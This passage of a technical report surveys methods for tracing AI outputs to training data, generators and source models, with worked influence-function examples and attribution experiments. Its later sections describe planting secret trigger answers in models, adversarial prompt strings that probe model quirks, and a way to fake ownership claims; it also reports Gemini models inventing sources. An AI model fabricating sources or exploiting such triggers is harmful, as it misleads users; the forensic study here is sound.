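$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

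Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimated change in the parameters when the developer deletes *z*. To get the change in a behaviour *g*(θ), such as the log-probability of a disputed sentence, multiply by the gradient of *g*:

$$g(\hat\theta_{-z})-g(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla g(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

An example therefore has a large influence if its gradient is large, if moving the parameters along that gradient changes the behaviour, and if doing so raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The inverse Hessian accounts for the third condition.

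### A check on three numbers

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. We can treat this mean as a very small trained model with one parameter, θ, because θ = 5 minimises the average of the losses *L*(*z*, θ) = ½(θ − *z*)² over these three values of *z*. Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 3, so the true leave-one-out change is −2.

In the formula, the gradient of the loss on 9 is θ̂ − *z* = 5 − 9 = −4. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so *H* = 1. With *n* = 3, the estimated change is −4/3, or about −1.33.

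The estimate has the right sign but is a third too small. With weight ε added to the 9, the exact minimum is (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε). This is a curve, and the formula follows its tangent, which is inaccurate for a change as large as deleting one number of three. In general, the true change in a mean is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, so with a million numbers the error would be about one part in a million. The estimate can be corrected by recomputing the curvature without the deleted example. The remaining two losses give a curvature of 2/3, and dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives the true change of −2.

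Deleting a large group is a big change even in a big dataset. The plaintiff who argues that Grok could not have made sexual deepfakes if xAI had filtered its data is making a claim about removing a whole category. Koh and Liang leave open how to handle such changes, because their formula depends on the model changing little. Adding up individual influences also fails for the two copies above, where each copy has an effect of 0 but the two together have an effect of 1.

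### Why deep networks strain the derivation

The mean has one best value, and training finds it exactly. A deep network violates the assumptions in at least four ways.

A neural network's training loss has no unique minimum. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so a network retrained without *z* may end up at a minimum far from the original. The derivation follows only the minimum nearest to the original one.

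The Hessian may have no inverse. Suppose a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two parameters. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the predictions, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and the formula divides by zero. The curvature can also be negative if training stopped somewhere other than a minimum. To fix this, Koh and Liang use damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. But the choice of λ affects the answer. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the formula multiplies an example's gradient by 1,000 without damping and by about 91 if λ is 0.01.

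Developers often stop training before it reaches any minimum, because further training costs money or makes the model worse on new data. The term ∇*R*(θ̂) is then not zero. Suppose the search for the mean of 2, 4 and 9 starts at θ = 0 and stops after one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.5. The average gradient at 0 is −5, so the step takes θ to 2.5. If the 9 had carried no weight, the gradient would have been −2 and θ would have reached 1. The true effect of dropping the 9 is therefore −1.5, but the influence formula, applied at 2.5, gives −2.17. According to Deng and colleagues, later work found that influence functions in deep networks estimate, roughly, the result of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were, rather than the leave-one-out effect.

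Training also depends on random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs on the same documents produce different models. A difference between a model trained with a document and one trained without it may be due to the seed. Researchers can average over many runs, but the average describes what the developer's procedure tends to produce and may not describe the model that produced the harmful output. The average is arguably the better basis for judging a developer's decision to include a dataset, since nobody knew at that point how chance would affect the result, but someone harmed by one model's output may care only about that model.

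### What later methods change

EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10<sup>18</sup> entries, too many to store or invert. EK-FAC first replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of two parts, the signals coming into the layer and the error signals coming back through it. EK-FAC treats these parts as statistically independent, so it can describe the layer's curvature with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each matrix has a million entries, compared with 10<sup>12</sup> for the layer's full curvature matrix. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. The result is still an influence function at the final parameters, so it needs damping and still has the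 problem of unfinished training.

TracIn does without the Hessian by following the training run. A training step on example *z* moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ), where η is the learning rate. This lowers the loss on a test example *z*′ by about η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions, usually over a few saved copies of the model (checkpoints) with parameters θ<sub>c</sub>:

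$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\nabla L(z',\theta_c)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_c)$$

This measures what happened when the model trained on *z*, rather than what would have happened without *z*. The two identical documents can both have positive scores, because training on either one lowers the loss, even though removing just one would change nothing. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers of large generative models usually use more elaborate optimisers.

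TRAK approximates the network near its final parameters by a linear model, for which influence is easy to calculate. It then compresses each example's gradient, which has as many entries as the model has parameters, into a few thousand or tens of thousands of random combinations. If φ<sub>i</sub> is the compressed gradient of training example *i*, φ′ that of the disputed output, Φ the table of all the training gradients, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the probability that the model gives to the right answer on example *i*, the score is:

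$$\varphi'^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The middle matrix stands in for the Hessian and is now small enough to invert directly. TRAK averages this calculation over several models, trained on different subsets or saved at different points, to reduce the noise from random seeds. The last factor is a problem for accountability, because a document the model has learned so well that *p<sub>i</sub>* is nearly 1 gets a score of nearly 0. Deng and colleagues report the same objection to influence functions in general, since a well-fitted example has a small gradient.

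Bayesian influence functions replace the single minimum with a distribution of models. A sampler makes many small random changes to the trained parameters, favouring those that keep the average loss low. The estimated effect of deleting *z* is the covariance, over these sampled models, between the behaviour *g* and the loss on *z*. If the models that fit *z* worse also tend to be less likely to produce the disputed sentence, deleting *z* should make the sentence less likely. For the data 2, 4 and 9, the natural distribution is normal with mean 5 and variance 1/3, and the covariance between θ and the loss on 9 is −1.33, the same as the classical estimate. The method needs no inverse Hessian, so it still works when the loss has flat directions. But the researcher has to decide how far the samples can be from the trained model, which is much like choosing λ.

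*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) deals with unfinished training and random seeds by differentiating through the entire training run. It fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the final model depends only on the weight of each training example. It then works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it reloads the model's state and that step's batch, calculates how each example's weight affected the final behaviour through that step, and passes the remaining sensitivity back to the step before. The sum of these effects over all steps is the metagradient, the exact rate at which the behaviour changes with each example's weight.

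In the one-step example above, the metagradient with respect to the weight of the 9 is 1.5, so MAGIC would correctly predict a change of −1.5. If training ran to completion, MAGIC would predict −1.33, while the actual change would be −2, because it too extends a tangent. For the same reason, Ilyas and Engstrom found its predictions nearly perfect when they removed a random 1% of the data, but worse when they removed 20%.

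MAGIC also requires that a small change in the weights produce only a small change in the metagradient, and many standard training procedures do not meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by starting the analysis from the model after a few hundred steps, but then the method cannot measure the effect of data used in those steps.

### What each method requires

| Method | What it estimates | What the investigator needs | Main cost |
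|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one document | Training data and code | A retraining per document, repeated over seeds |
| Shapley value | A document's share of the total effect | Training data and code | Training on every subset, or on many sampled ones |
| Datamodel | Effect of removing any group, if effects add up | Training data and code | Many trainings on random subsets |
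| EK-FAC | Approximate effect of a small change in weight | Final parameters and training data | Fitting the layer matrices, then a gradient per document |
| TracIn | Change in loss from training on a document | Checkpoints, learning rates and training data | A gradient per document at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | Average effect over several models | Several models or checkpoints, and training data | A gradient per document for each model |
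| Bayesian influence function | Average effect over models near the final one | Final parameters and training data | The loss on each document under many sampled models |
| MAGIC | Effect on one particular model | Training data, code, seeds and data order | Three to five times the cost of training, per output |

All of these methods need both the model's weights and its training documents, so none works with black-box access. An outsider who downloads the weights can test a suspected document, but cannot compare it with the other training documents that might explain the output. A plaintiff who wants this kind of evidence therefore needs the developer's cooperation or a court order. MAGIC also requires a record detailed enough to repeat the training run exactly.

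The fastest method depends on the number of outputs in dispute. Ilyas and Engstrom report that for a single output of a small image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one chip, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC has to repeat its backward pass for each new output, whereas the other two can reuse most of their work. For a company that expects questions regularly, Deng and colleagues recommend doing part of the work in advance: multiplying each training document's gradient by the inverse Hessian, compressing the result and storing it. The company can then score each document by multiplying its stored result by the gradient for the output in question.

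*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can measure influence on a weighted combination of many outputs. The paper's methods choose a few informative combinations and use them to approximate the influence of every document on every output. A company could use this to survey thousands of outputs, but it wouldn't help in a dispute over one output, because there are no others to combine it with.

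### Credit attached to each output

A provider could build a system that names its sources as it writes, instead of working backwards from a disputed output. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study whether such a system could guarantee that it credits every source that mattered. "Autoregressive" models write one token at a time, as language models do. The sources they analyze are documents the model consults while answering, such as those in a searchable database, not its training data. Each source is either credited or not, which should be easier to decide than its Shapley share.

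They use a definition that other researchers proposed in 2024 for learning algorithms. The system returns a text and a list of credited documents. The definition requires that, for each document, either the system always credits it or the outputs that do not credit it follow nearly the same distribution as the outputs of a system that never had the document. "Nearly" means that the probability of any event under one distribution is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times its probability under the other, plus δ. (This ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the weight in the influence function.) If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical.

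A natural plan is to enforce this condition on every token and credit every document that any token credits. Cohen and Zhang prove that the plan can fail completely, using a model with one document and two tokens, *a* and *b*:

1. The first token is *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, with or without the document, and the system gives no credit.
2. After *a*, a system with the document writes *a* half the time and credits it, and writes *b* half the time without credit. A system without the document always writes *b*.
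3. After *b*, both systems write *a*, and the system with the document always credits it.

Every step satisfies the condition with no error. But the system with the document can produce only one uncredited text, *ab*, so *ab* has a probability of 100% among its uncredited outputs. A system without the document writes *ab* with probability *p*. The two distributions are far apart if *p* is 1%, and *p* can be arbitrarily small. They differ because a later decision to give credit changes which first tokens appear among the uncredited texts. Differential privacy, the related guarantee that an output reveals little about any one record, does not fail in this way when a model applies it token by token.

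The other plan is to wrap an existing model in a program that adds credit. The program may query the model, but it must leave the distribution of the model's texts unchanged. It also must not credit documents much more often than necessary, since crediting every document would satisfy the definition but be uninformative. Cohen and Zhang prove that with δ = 0, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the output.

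In their proof, the model contains a secret string of ℓ binary digits. The model writes random digits, except that if the first ℓ match the secret, the document makes the next digit more likely to be 1. Finding the secret by querying the model takes on the order of 2<sup>ℓ</sup> attempts. But the best crediting system must credit the document with a fixed probability whenever the text so far matches the beginning of the secret, and never otherwise. Anyone with such a system could discover the secret quickly, one digit at a time. If the system itself took little computation to run, that would contradict the difficulty of finding the secret.

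In the same example, the document changes the distribution of the model's texts by at most 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which nobody could detect for a text of ordinary length. Under the definition, even the best system must still have a fixed probability of crediting the document. Cohen and Zhang themselves question whether a good definition of credit would require this.

Their results leave several approaches open. The exponential bound concerns the worst case, so assigning credit may be easier for ordinary models. The bound applies only if δ is zero and the program preserves the model's texts exactly, and relaxing either requirement might help. It also assumes black-box access. Someone who can look inside the models used in the proof and read the secret can assign credit efficiently. Although token-by-token credit fails in general, it might work for models that meet some additional condition.

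Extending the guarantee to training data would be harder still. Applying the definition to the training process produces a single list of credited documents for all of the model's outputs. Linking each output to particular training documents would require a guarantee that covers training and all later answers together. Cohen and Zhang leave that problem open and expect it to be at least as difficult as the corresponding problem in differential privacy.

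## Experiments that name the source model from its images or text

To test whether a method can name the model behind an output, an experimenter generates outputs from several models, hides the labels and counts how often the method names the right one. This takes far less computation than testing whether a training document influenced a model, because the experimenter then has to train the model again without that document. The accuracy in naming the source model is often close to 100%, but it depends on which models the experimenter included, what settings they ran with and how the outputs were changed afterwards.

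### Choosing among known image generators

In 2019 Yu, Davis and Fritz showed that images from GANs carry distinctive fingerprints, according to *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). In a GAN (generative adversarial network), one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers later found similar traces in diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. By 2025 Xu, Zhang and Shi could sort images into 13 classes (12 generators plus real images) with 91% accuracy.

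In August 2026, Livne and colleagues trained a small network on 750 images from each of 25 generators and tested it on another 400 from each. The network scores every generator on each 64-by-64-pixel square of an image, and the program averages the scores over the image. This method identified the right generator for 98.9% of the test images, compared with 62.0% for the best of four earlier methods. With only a single square, 0.4% of a typical image, it was right 91.9% of the time. Training on 75 images per generator instead of 750 lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

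All 25 generators had received the same captions and run at their default settings. Livne and colleagues therefore repeated the test on images that other people had collected from 27 open and commercial generators, with mixed prompts, sizes and settings. Accuracy fell to 95.0%, more than quadrupling the error rate. They could not tell how much of the trace comes from the model and how much from settings such as the number of denoising steps, so changing those settings may also change the trace. Xu, Zhang and Shi, however, found that sources remained distinguishable across settings.

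About 85% of the errors confused close relatives, such as two customised versions of the same base model. These errors matter a great deal in a dispute over which of several companies customised the base model, but hardly at all in a dispute over who built it.

Peng and colleagues tested fewer generators under stricter control. They chose the four highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each model made four images for each of 1,000 kinds of object. A standard network trained on most of these objects correctly named the source of all 3,200 images of the other 200. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and possibly higher because images from the same prompt are not independent. The network made about one error in 94 on another 6,400 images, which showed several things in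 relation to each other.

People do much worse. Peng and colleagues showed 69 participants nine example images from each of two models, then asked them to sort ten new ones. They were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 61 participants, told to compare style, texture and background, reached 71.6%. A judge or juror therefore cannot reliably check such a match by eye and has to rely on the measured error rate.

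The four models' images differ in texture, color and content. Thirty-eight texture measurements were enough to identify the source model with 99.8% accuracy. Even written descriptions of the backgrounds allowed 71.8% accuracy, because HiDream tends to add windows and brick, FLUX.2 tends toward warm tones, and Qwen-Image tends toward dark and green ones. Livne and colleagues' network relies mainly on fine detail. Its accuracy fell to 13.8% when they removed the finer half of the spatial frequencies, but only to 46.1% when they removed the coarser half.

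When researchers added the fine detail of one generator's images to real photographs, the attribution network credited the photographs to that generator more often as the added detail got stronger. A match therefore shows that an image contains a generator's texture, which someone could also have added deliberately.

### When the true generator is not on the list

Peng and colleagues retrained their network on images from three of the four models and tested it on images from the fourth, which it had no option to name. It attributed 93% of HiDream's images to FLUX.2, and 77% of Qwen-Image's to HiDream. They also gave the original four-model network 10,000 real photographs, and it assigned FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%. If examiners don't first establish that an image is AI-generated, they could accuse FLUX.2's developer over a real photograph.

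The obvious safeguard is to reject an image when the network is unsure. To test it, Livne and colleagues trained on 17 of the 27 generators and left out the other ten, repeating this with five random splits. They set the threshold so that 95% of images from the known generators passed. Results for the missing generators varied enormously:

| Generator left out of training | Share of its images rejected as unknown |
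|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 99% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion | 41% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The rejection rate averaged about 52% across all the generators they left out. The other 48% of images were attributed to the wrong generator. Since 95% of images from known generators pass the threshold and 48% from unknown ones also do, passing only about doubles the odds that the true source is on the list.

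Some of the failures occurred because the missing generator resembled a related one on the list, as Midjourney 6 resembled Midjourney 7. But the network also failed on DALL·E 3, which had no relative on the list, so an examiner can't assume that the network will recognize an unrelated generator as unlisted. Without examples from Grok, the network attributed 87% of Grok 2's images to some other generator. Grok 2 is older than the model in the Tennessee case, but a similar error is possible there.

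A better remedy is to add the missing generators to the network. Livne and colleagues did this for the ten new generators by refitting only the network's last layer, which took about two minutes. The network then identified the new generators correctly 85.1% of the time, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. With only ten labelled images from each of nine generators in another collection, the same approach reached 72% accuracy. An examiner can therefore add a new generator quickly, but must first suspect it and obtain images from it.

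The network can also help when nobody suspects a particular generator. Livne and colleagues grouped images from the ten missing generators by the features the network had computed, without using any labels. This produced between five and nine groups, depending on the split, and on average 93% of images belonged to their group's main generator. Generators that were merged into one group were usually related. If pictures from several victims fell into the same group, police could treat that as a lead that one tool made them all, even without knowing which tool.

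### What compression, resizing and cropping do

Most disputed images have passed through a social network or messaging app, which may compress and resize them. JPEG compression weakens the fine detail that Livne and colleagues' network relies on. They trained another version on compressed, blurred and resized copies as well as clean ones. It scored 98.0% on clean images, less than a percentage point below the original network, and its accuracy declined gradually as the edits became stronger. Heavy blur reduced accuracy the most. This version had learned to use coarser patterns, and was still 83.3% accurate without the finer half of the frequencies. But each of its training images had at most one kind of edit, while a shared image may have been both compressed and resized.

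Peng and colleagues' network still identified the source model perfectly when images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and was 84.7% accurate at 2 by 2. Four pixels cannot preserve texture, so the network must have used the colours and brightness typical of each model's images. A user could easily change these by asking for a dark scene or applying a filter. The researchers had also trained the network on images with the same damage as the test images, whereas an examiner rarely knows exactly what has happened to a file.

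Reconstruction-based attribution tests whether a particular generator made an image, without a classifier trained on a list of generators. An examiner passes the image through the generator's encoder, which compresses it, and then through its decoder, which turns the compressed version back into pixels. The examiner then measures how much the image has changed. An image made by that decoder changes little because it is already close to something the decoder can produce, while an image from elsewhere usually changes more.

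The amount of change also depends on the image, since a plain sky is easier to reconstruct than a crowd. A method called AEDR corrects for this by running the image through the encoder and decoder twice and taking the ratio of the two changes.

Editing an image disturbs these measurements. The decoder would not have produced added noise, so even the true source reproduces a noisy image badly. Blur removes detail that is hard to reconstruct, which can make images from other generators look like matches. Resizing moves the image off the pixel grid on which the decoder built it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* that a single overall score mixes such effects with the evidence about the source.

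Their method, SpCon, also reconstructs the image twice, but it compares the changes separately for three colours and 16 bands of spatial frequency, from coarse to fine. For colour *k* and band *b*, it computes:

$$z_{k,b}=\log E_{1,k,b}-\log E_{2,k,b}$$

Here *E*<sub>1</sub> is the energy (the sum of squared strengths) of the first change in that colour and band, and *E*<sub>2</sub> is that of the second. If an edit doubles both energies in one band, the difference between their logarithms stays the same, even if the edit affects other bands differently. SpCon compares the resulting 48 numbers with those from the candidate's sample images, both clean and after six common edits.

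Wang and colleagues tested 500 images from each of seven generators and 500 real photographs. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen image from the right generator scores higher than a randomly chosen image from another source. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | AEDR | SpCon | Did SpCon's samples include this edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
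| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 0.87 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Moderate noise | 0.66 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Resizing to three-quarters | 0.55 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Resizing to five-eighths | 0.52 | 0.90 | No |
| Flipping | 0.60 | 0.95 | No |
| Cropping to five-eighths | 0.51 | 0.75 | No |

Flipping an image ruins AEDR's score, even though every detail stays visible. SpCon holds up better, but the version in the table also used sample images from all the rival sources. With samples from the candidate alone, SpCon averaged 0.88 over 35 conditions, compared with 0.82 for AEDR.

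SpCon's score fell as more edits were combined, from 0.98 after one edit to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. Wang and colleagues also sent images through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook. When choosing among the seven generators, SpCon was right for 99.8% of clean images but 87.2% of those sent through the three platforms.

Reconstruction requires the candidate model's encoder and decoder, and it cannot reliably distinguish generators that share them. An examiner in the Tennessee case could test the published versions of Stable Diffusion this way, but would need xAI's help to test Grok.

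### Naming the lab behind a text

For text, Sun and colleagues' *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) used a design similar to Peng and colleagues', with a classifier that separates the outputs of a set of models fixed in advance. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues instead gave a general-purpose language model a single text and asked which AI model had written it. The model received no list of candidates, no writing samples and no access to the web.

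The texts came from 34 models by 11 labs, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model was asked for 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, and a few refusals left 2,542 texts. Five models served as detectors. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 971 of the 973 texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (99.8%). Its accuracy was 35.1% on texts from the other eight labs and 59.9% overall.

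Fable 5.2 did worse on narrower questions, naming the right model family, such as Claude Opus, for 41.0% of the texts and the exact model for 10.7%. Nearly all the exact matches were for texts by the ten oldest models. It identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead, probably because its training data included little or no writing from the newer one. Regulators will therefore rarely be able to use a detector like this to find out which version of a product caused harm.

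Accuracy also depends on which model acts as the detector. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon nearly matched Fable 5.2 on texts from the three big labs but reached only 19.8% and 12.0% on texts from the other labs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the right lab for 58.8% of the big labs' texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 28.7%. These last two models answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for almost every text.

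The big labs' styles are evidently still distinct, even though different models often answer the same request similarly. The detectors explained their answers, and the three best largely agreed on what to look for. GPT models hedge their claims and drop the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models use dry wit, understated endings and spaces around dashes. Gemini models overuse adjectives and clichés, and invent sources for news articles. Standardising the punctuation would remove some of these cues, and a user could ask for a different style.

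The results held in seven other languages, including Bulgarian and Japanese, where Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of the opinion pieces written by the big labs' models. The study offers little evidence about short texts, such as a threatening message or a fake product review, because only 29 of the 973 English texts from the big labs' models had fewer than 500 words.

### What an answer of "Anthropic" is worth

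The 99.8% is the share of the big labs' texts that the detector got right, not the chance that a given answer is correct. Fable 5.2 attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, and Anthropic's models had written 51% of them. It attributed 776 to OpenAI and was right for 39% of them. It named the other eight labs less often than it should have, but was right 79% of the time when it did.

Fable 5.2 recognised 99.3% of Anthropic's texts but also attributed 290 of the 2,243 texts from other labs to Anthropic, a false-match rate of 13%. By the odds calculation in the first section, an answer of "Anthropic" therefore multiplies the odds that the text came from Anthropic by less than 8. Detecting AI writing is far more reliable. In another experiment by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents in English as AI-written. Using the prompt for naming the model presupposes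 that an AI wrote the text, so an investigator has to run the detection test first.

The 51% also depends on the mix of texts. Desai and colleagues took about the same number from each model, so the eight smaller labs supplied 62% of the total. If the three big labs had written 95% of the texts, in equal shares, and the error rates had stayed the same, about 97% of the "Anthropic" answers would be right. A school whose pupils nearly all use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is closer to this mix. For an investigator of a spam network that runs downloaded models, the share of right answers would be closer to 51%, or lower.

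### Why texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 went to Claude

Many of the false matches to Anthropic came from two models, Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot and GLM-5.3 by its competitor Zhipu. The detectors Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the two models' texts to Claude. The models may have inherited Claude's style through distillation, which Anthropic has accused both companies of. Alternatively, the detectors may have failed to identify the models and defaulted to a familiar name.

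The second explanation is plausible because both models came out after Fable 5.2's training data ended in June 2026. But a new model can still be recognisable as its lab's work. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right lab for the newest model tested from each of eight labs. It also shows the rate for an earlier model from each lab, which had the highest rate of that lab's models or tied for it.

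| Lab | Earlier model | Right lab | Newest model tested | Right lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | Gemini 4 Argon | 100% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 93% | Kimi K3 | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B | 89% | Qwen3.8 Max | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 67% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15% |
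| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | 26% | GLM-5.3 | 0% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0% |

Moonshot's style seems to have changed between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, because if the two models wrote alike, Fable 5.2 would probably have named Moonshot at least some of the time. The evidence for a similar change in GLM-5.3 is weaker, because Fable 5.2 had rarely recognised Zhipu's earlier models either.

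Desai and colleagues also examined the reasons the detectors gave. When a detector attributed a text from an open model to Claude, it usually cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that Claude was a default guess. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the texts from an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude in this way. But for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted Claude's dry wit. Opus 5.5 also noted Claude's habit of returning to the opening at the end, and Argon noted Claude's spaced dashes. The detectors found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A statistical analysis of style that did not use the detectors showed the same shifts.

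Inherited style is therefore the better explanation for these two models. It does not prove distillation, since a model could also pick up Claude's habits from the many web pages Claude has helped write. The detector's reasons are also imperfect evidence, because it may list Claude-like features to justify an answer it has already chosen. Under either explanation, the detector accuses Anthropic instead of Moonshot or Zhipu.

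The three best detectors also misattributed most texts from xAI's Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's two newest models to GPT. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits in those texts too.

### From a test score to one disputed item

Closed-set accuracy is a good guide to a single item if other evidence has already narrowed the list of possible models and the examiner tests the method on similar material. If payment records showed that the app in the Tennessee case had sent requests only to Grok and Stable Diffusion, an examiner could use the same app to alter several hundred harmless photographs with each model, send the results through Discord and train a network on some of them. The network's accuracy on the rest would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on the disputed pictures. The published figures are a weaker guide because the experiments on controlled image sets used pictures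 generated entirely from text, while the girls' images were altered photographs.

Without such a list, repeating the test adds less evidence than it seems to. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, so their agreement on Claude can't rule out Kimi K3. If their errors were independent and each was wrong one time in ten, all three would be wrong about only one text in a thousand, but here they share the same error. Testing more texts from the same source doesn't solve this either. If an account posted ten articles written by Kimi K3, an investigator would probably get "Claude" at least nine times.

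Such a match is still a good reason to ask Anthropic to search its logs. If Anthropic keeps complete records of what its models write and doesn't find the text, the investigator should test models that write like Claude, starting with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

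## Experiments that identify a model by querying it or comparing weights

An investigator who can query a suspect model or inspect its weights can gather evidence beyond a single disputed text, for example by choosing prompts that bring out differences between candidate models. They can also investigate whether one model descends from another, or whether an online service runs the model it advertises. A developer may need these answers to enforce a licence, and a company that discovers a fault in a base model may need them to identify which of its products inherited it.

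Asking a model its name doesn't reliably identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. An operator can also dictate the answer in a system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message.

Implanted and natural fingerprints are a better guide, though *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a match on natural features generally gives only a probability.

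### Planting secret answers

An owner can train a model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, then put those questions to a suspect model. But anyone could query a stranger's model, note some odd answers and claim to have planted them. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to prevent this with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number that changes completely if one character changes. Their method has five steps:

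1. The owner writes ten questions, which may be random strings of tokens or sensible questions that users would rarely ask.
2. The owner fixes a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, a program hashes the question together with all ten questions and the whole answer list. The last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer.
4. The owner trains the model until it gives each selected answer with a probability of at least 90%.
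5. To prove ownership, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can then recompute the answers and query the suspect model. Two correct answers out of ten count as proof.

Models without the fingerprint gave a selected answer less than once in 1,000 tries. If the ten questions are independent, the chance of two or more accidental matches is about 1 in 22,000. This figure is calculated rather than counted from errors on real models.

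The hash protects less well against a dishonest claimant. Guessing all ten answers is practically impossible, but the test requires only two. A cheat could choose nine questions that someone else's model already answers with phrases on the list, then repeatedly reword a tenth question. Each rewording reassigns all the answers, so at least two of the nine would match the model's answers after about 1,900 attempts on average, which would take a computer less than a second. Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims in favor of whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version of the model, but the cheat's questions would work on that version too. Owners could prevent this by depositing their questions with a third party before release.

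System prompts can also stop a model from giving a planted answer. When the operator told a model to talk like a pirate, fingerprints made with ordinary training failed completely. Russinovich and colleagues therefore also trained models on the secret questions under many different system prompts. These models gave the planted answers to random questions more than 99% of the time under all seven test prompts, and to natural questions 83% of the time on average.

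### Finding quirks that are already there

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which identifies a model by its existing quirks. It relies on these because an owner cannot plant a secret in a model that is already public. The investigator needs the base model's weights but only needs to query the suspect model.

The program starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and a pair of words. It adds a string of tokens to the instruction and keeps changing them until the base model is almost equally likely to output either word, with the first slightly more likely, and is unlikely to output anything else. A descendant of the base model usually still favors the first word, while there is no particular reason for an unrelated model to do so. The program repeats this for 300 pairs, which gives 300 yes-or-no features.

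If the suspect's API reports token probabilities, the investigator can read the preferences from them. Otherwise, the investigator asks each question about 100 times and counts the answers, which takes 30,000 queries. The suspect counts as a descendant if it agrees with the base model unusually often compared with models known to be unrelated.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and 693 variants of them. Without access to probabilities, it identified between 81% and 98% of the variants, depending on the base model and the type of change. Its false-match rate was never above 1.5%. For Llama 3 8B, an earlier method called TRAP wrongly matched at least half of the unrelated models.

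The evidence on false matches is narrower than the number of variants suggests, because the unrelated suspects for each base model were variants of the other four. Hundreds of tests therefore represent only four alternative origins, and they can't measure how often LLMPrint would confuse two models that different companies had trained on nearly the same data.

### Comparing answers with those of control models

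*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only query access to the models it compares. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several control models, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". It records the first token of each reply and calculates how often the suspect's token matches that of each other model.

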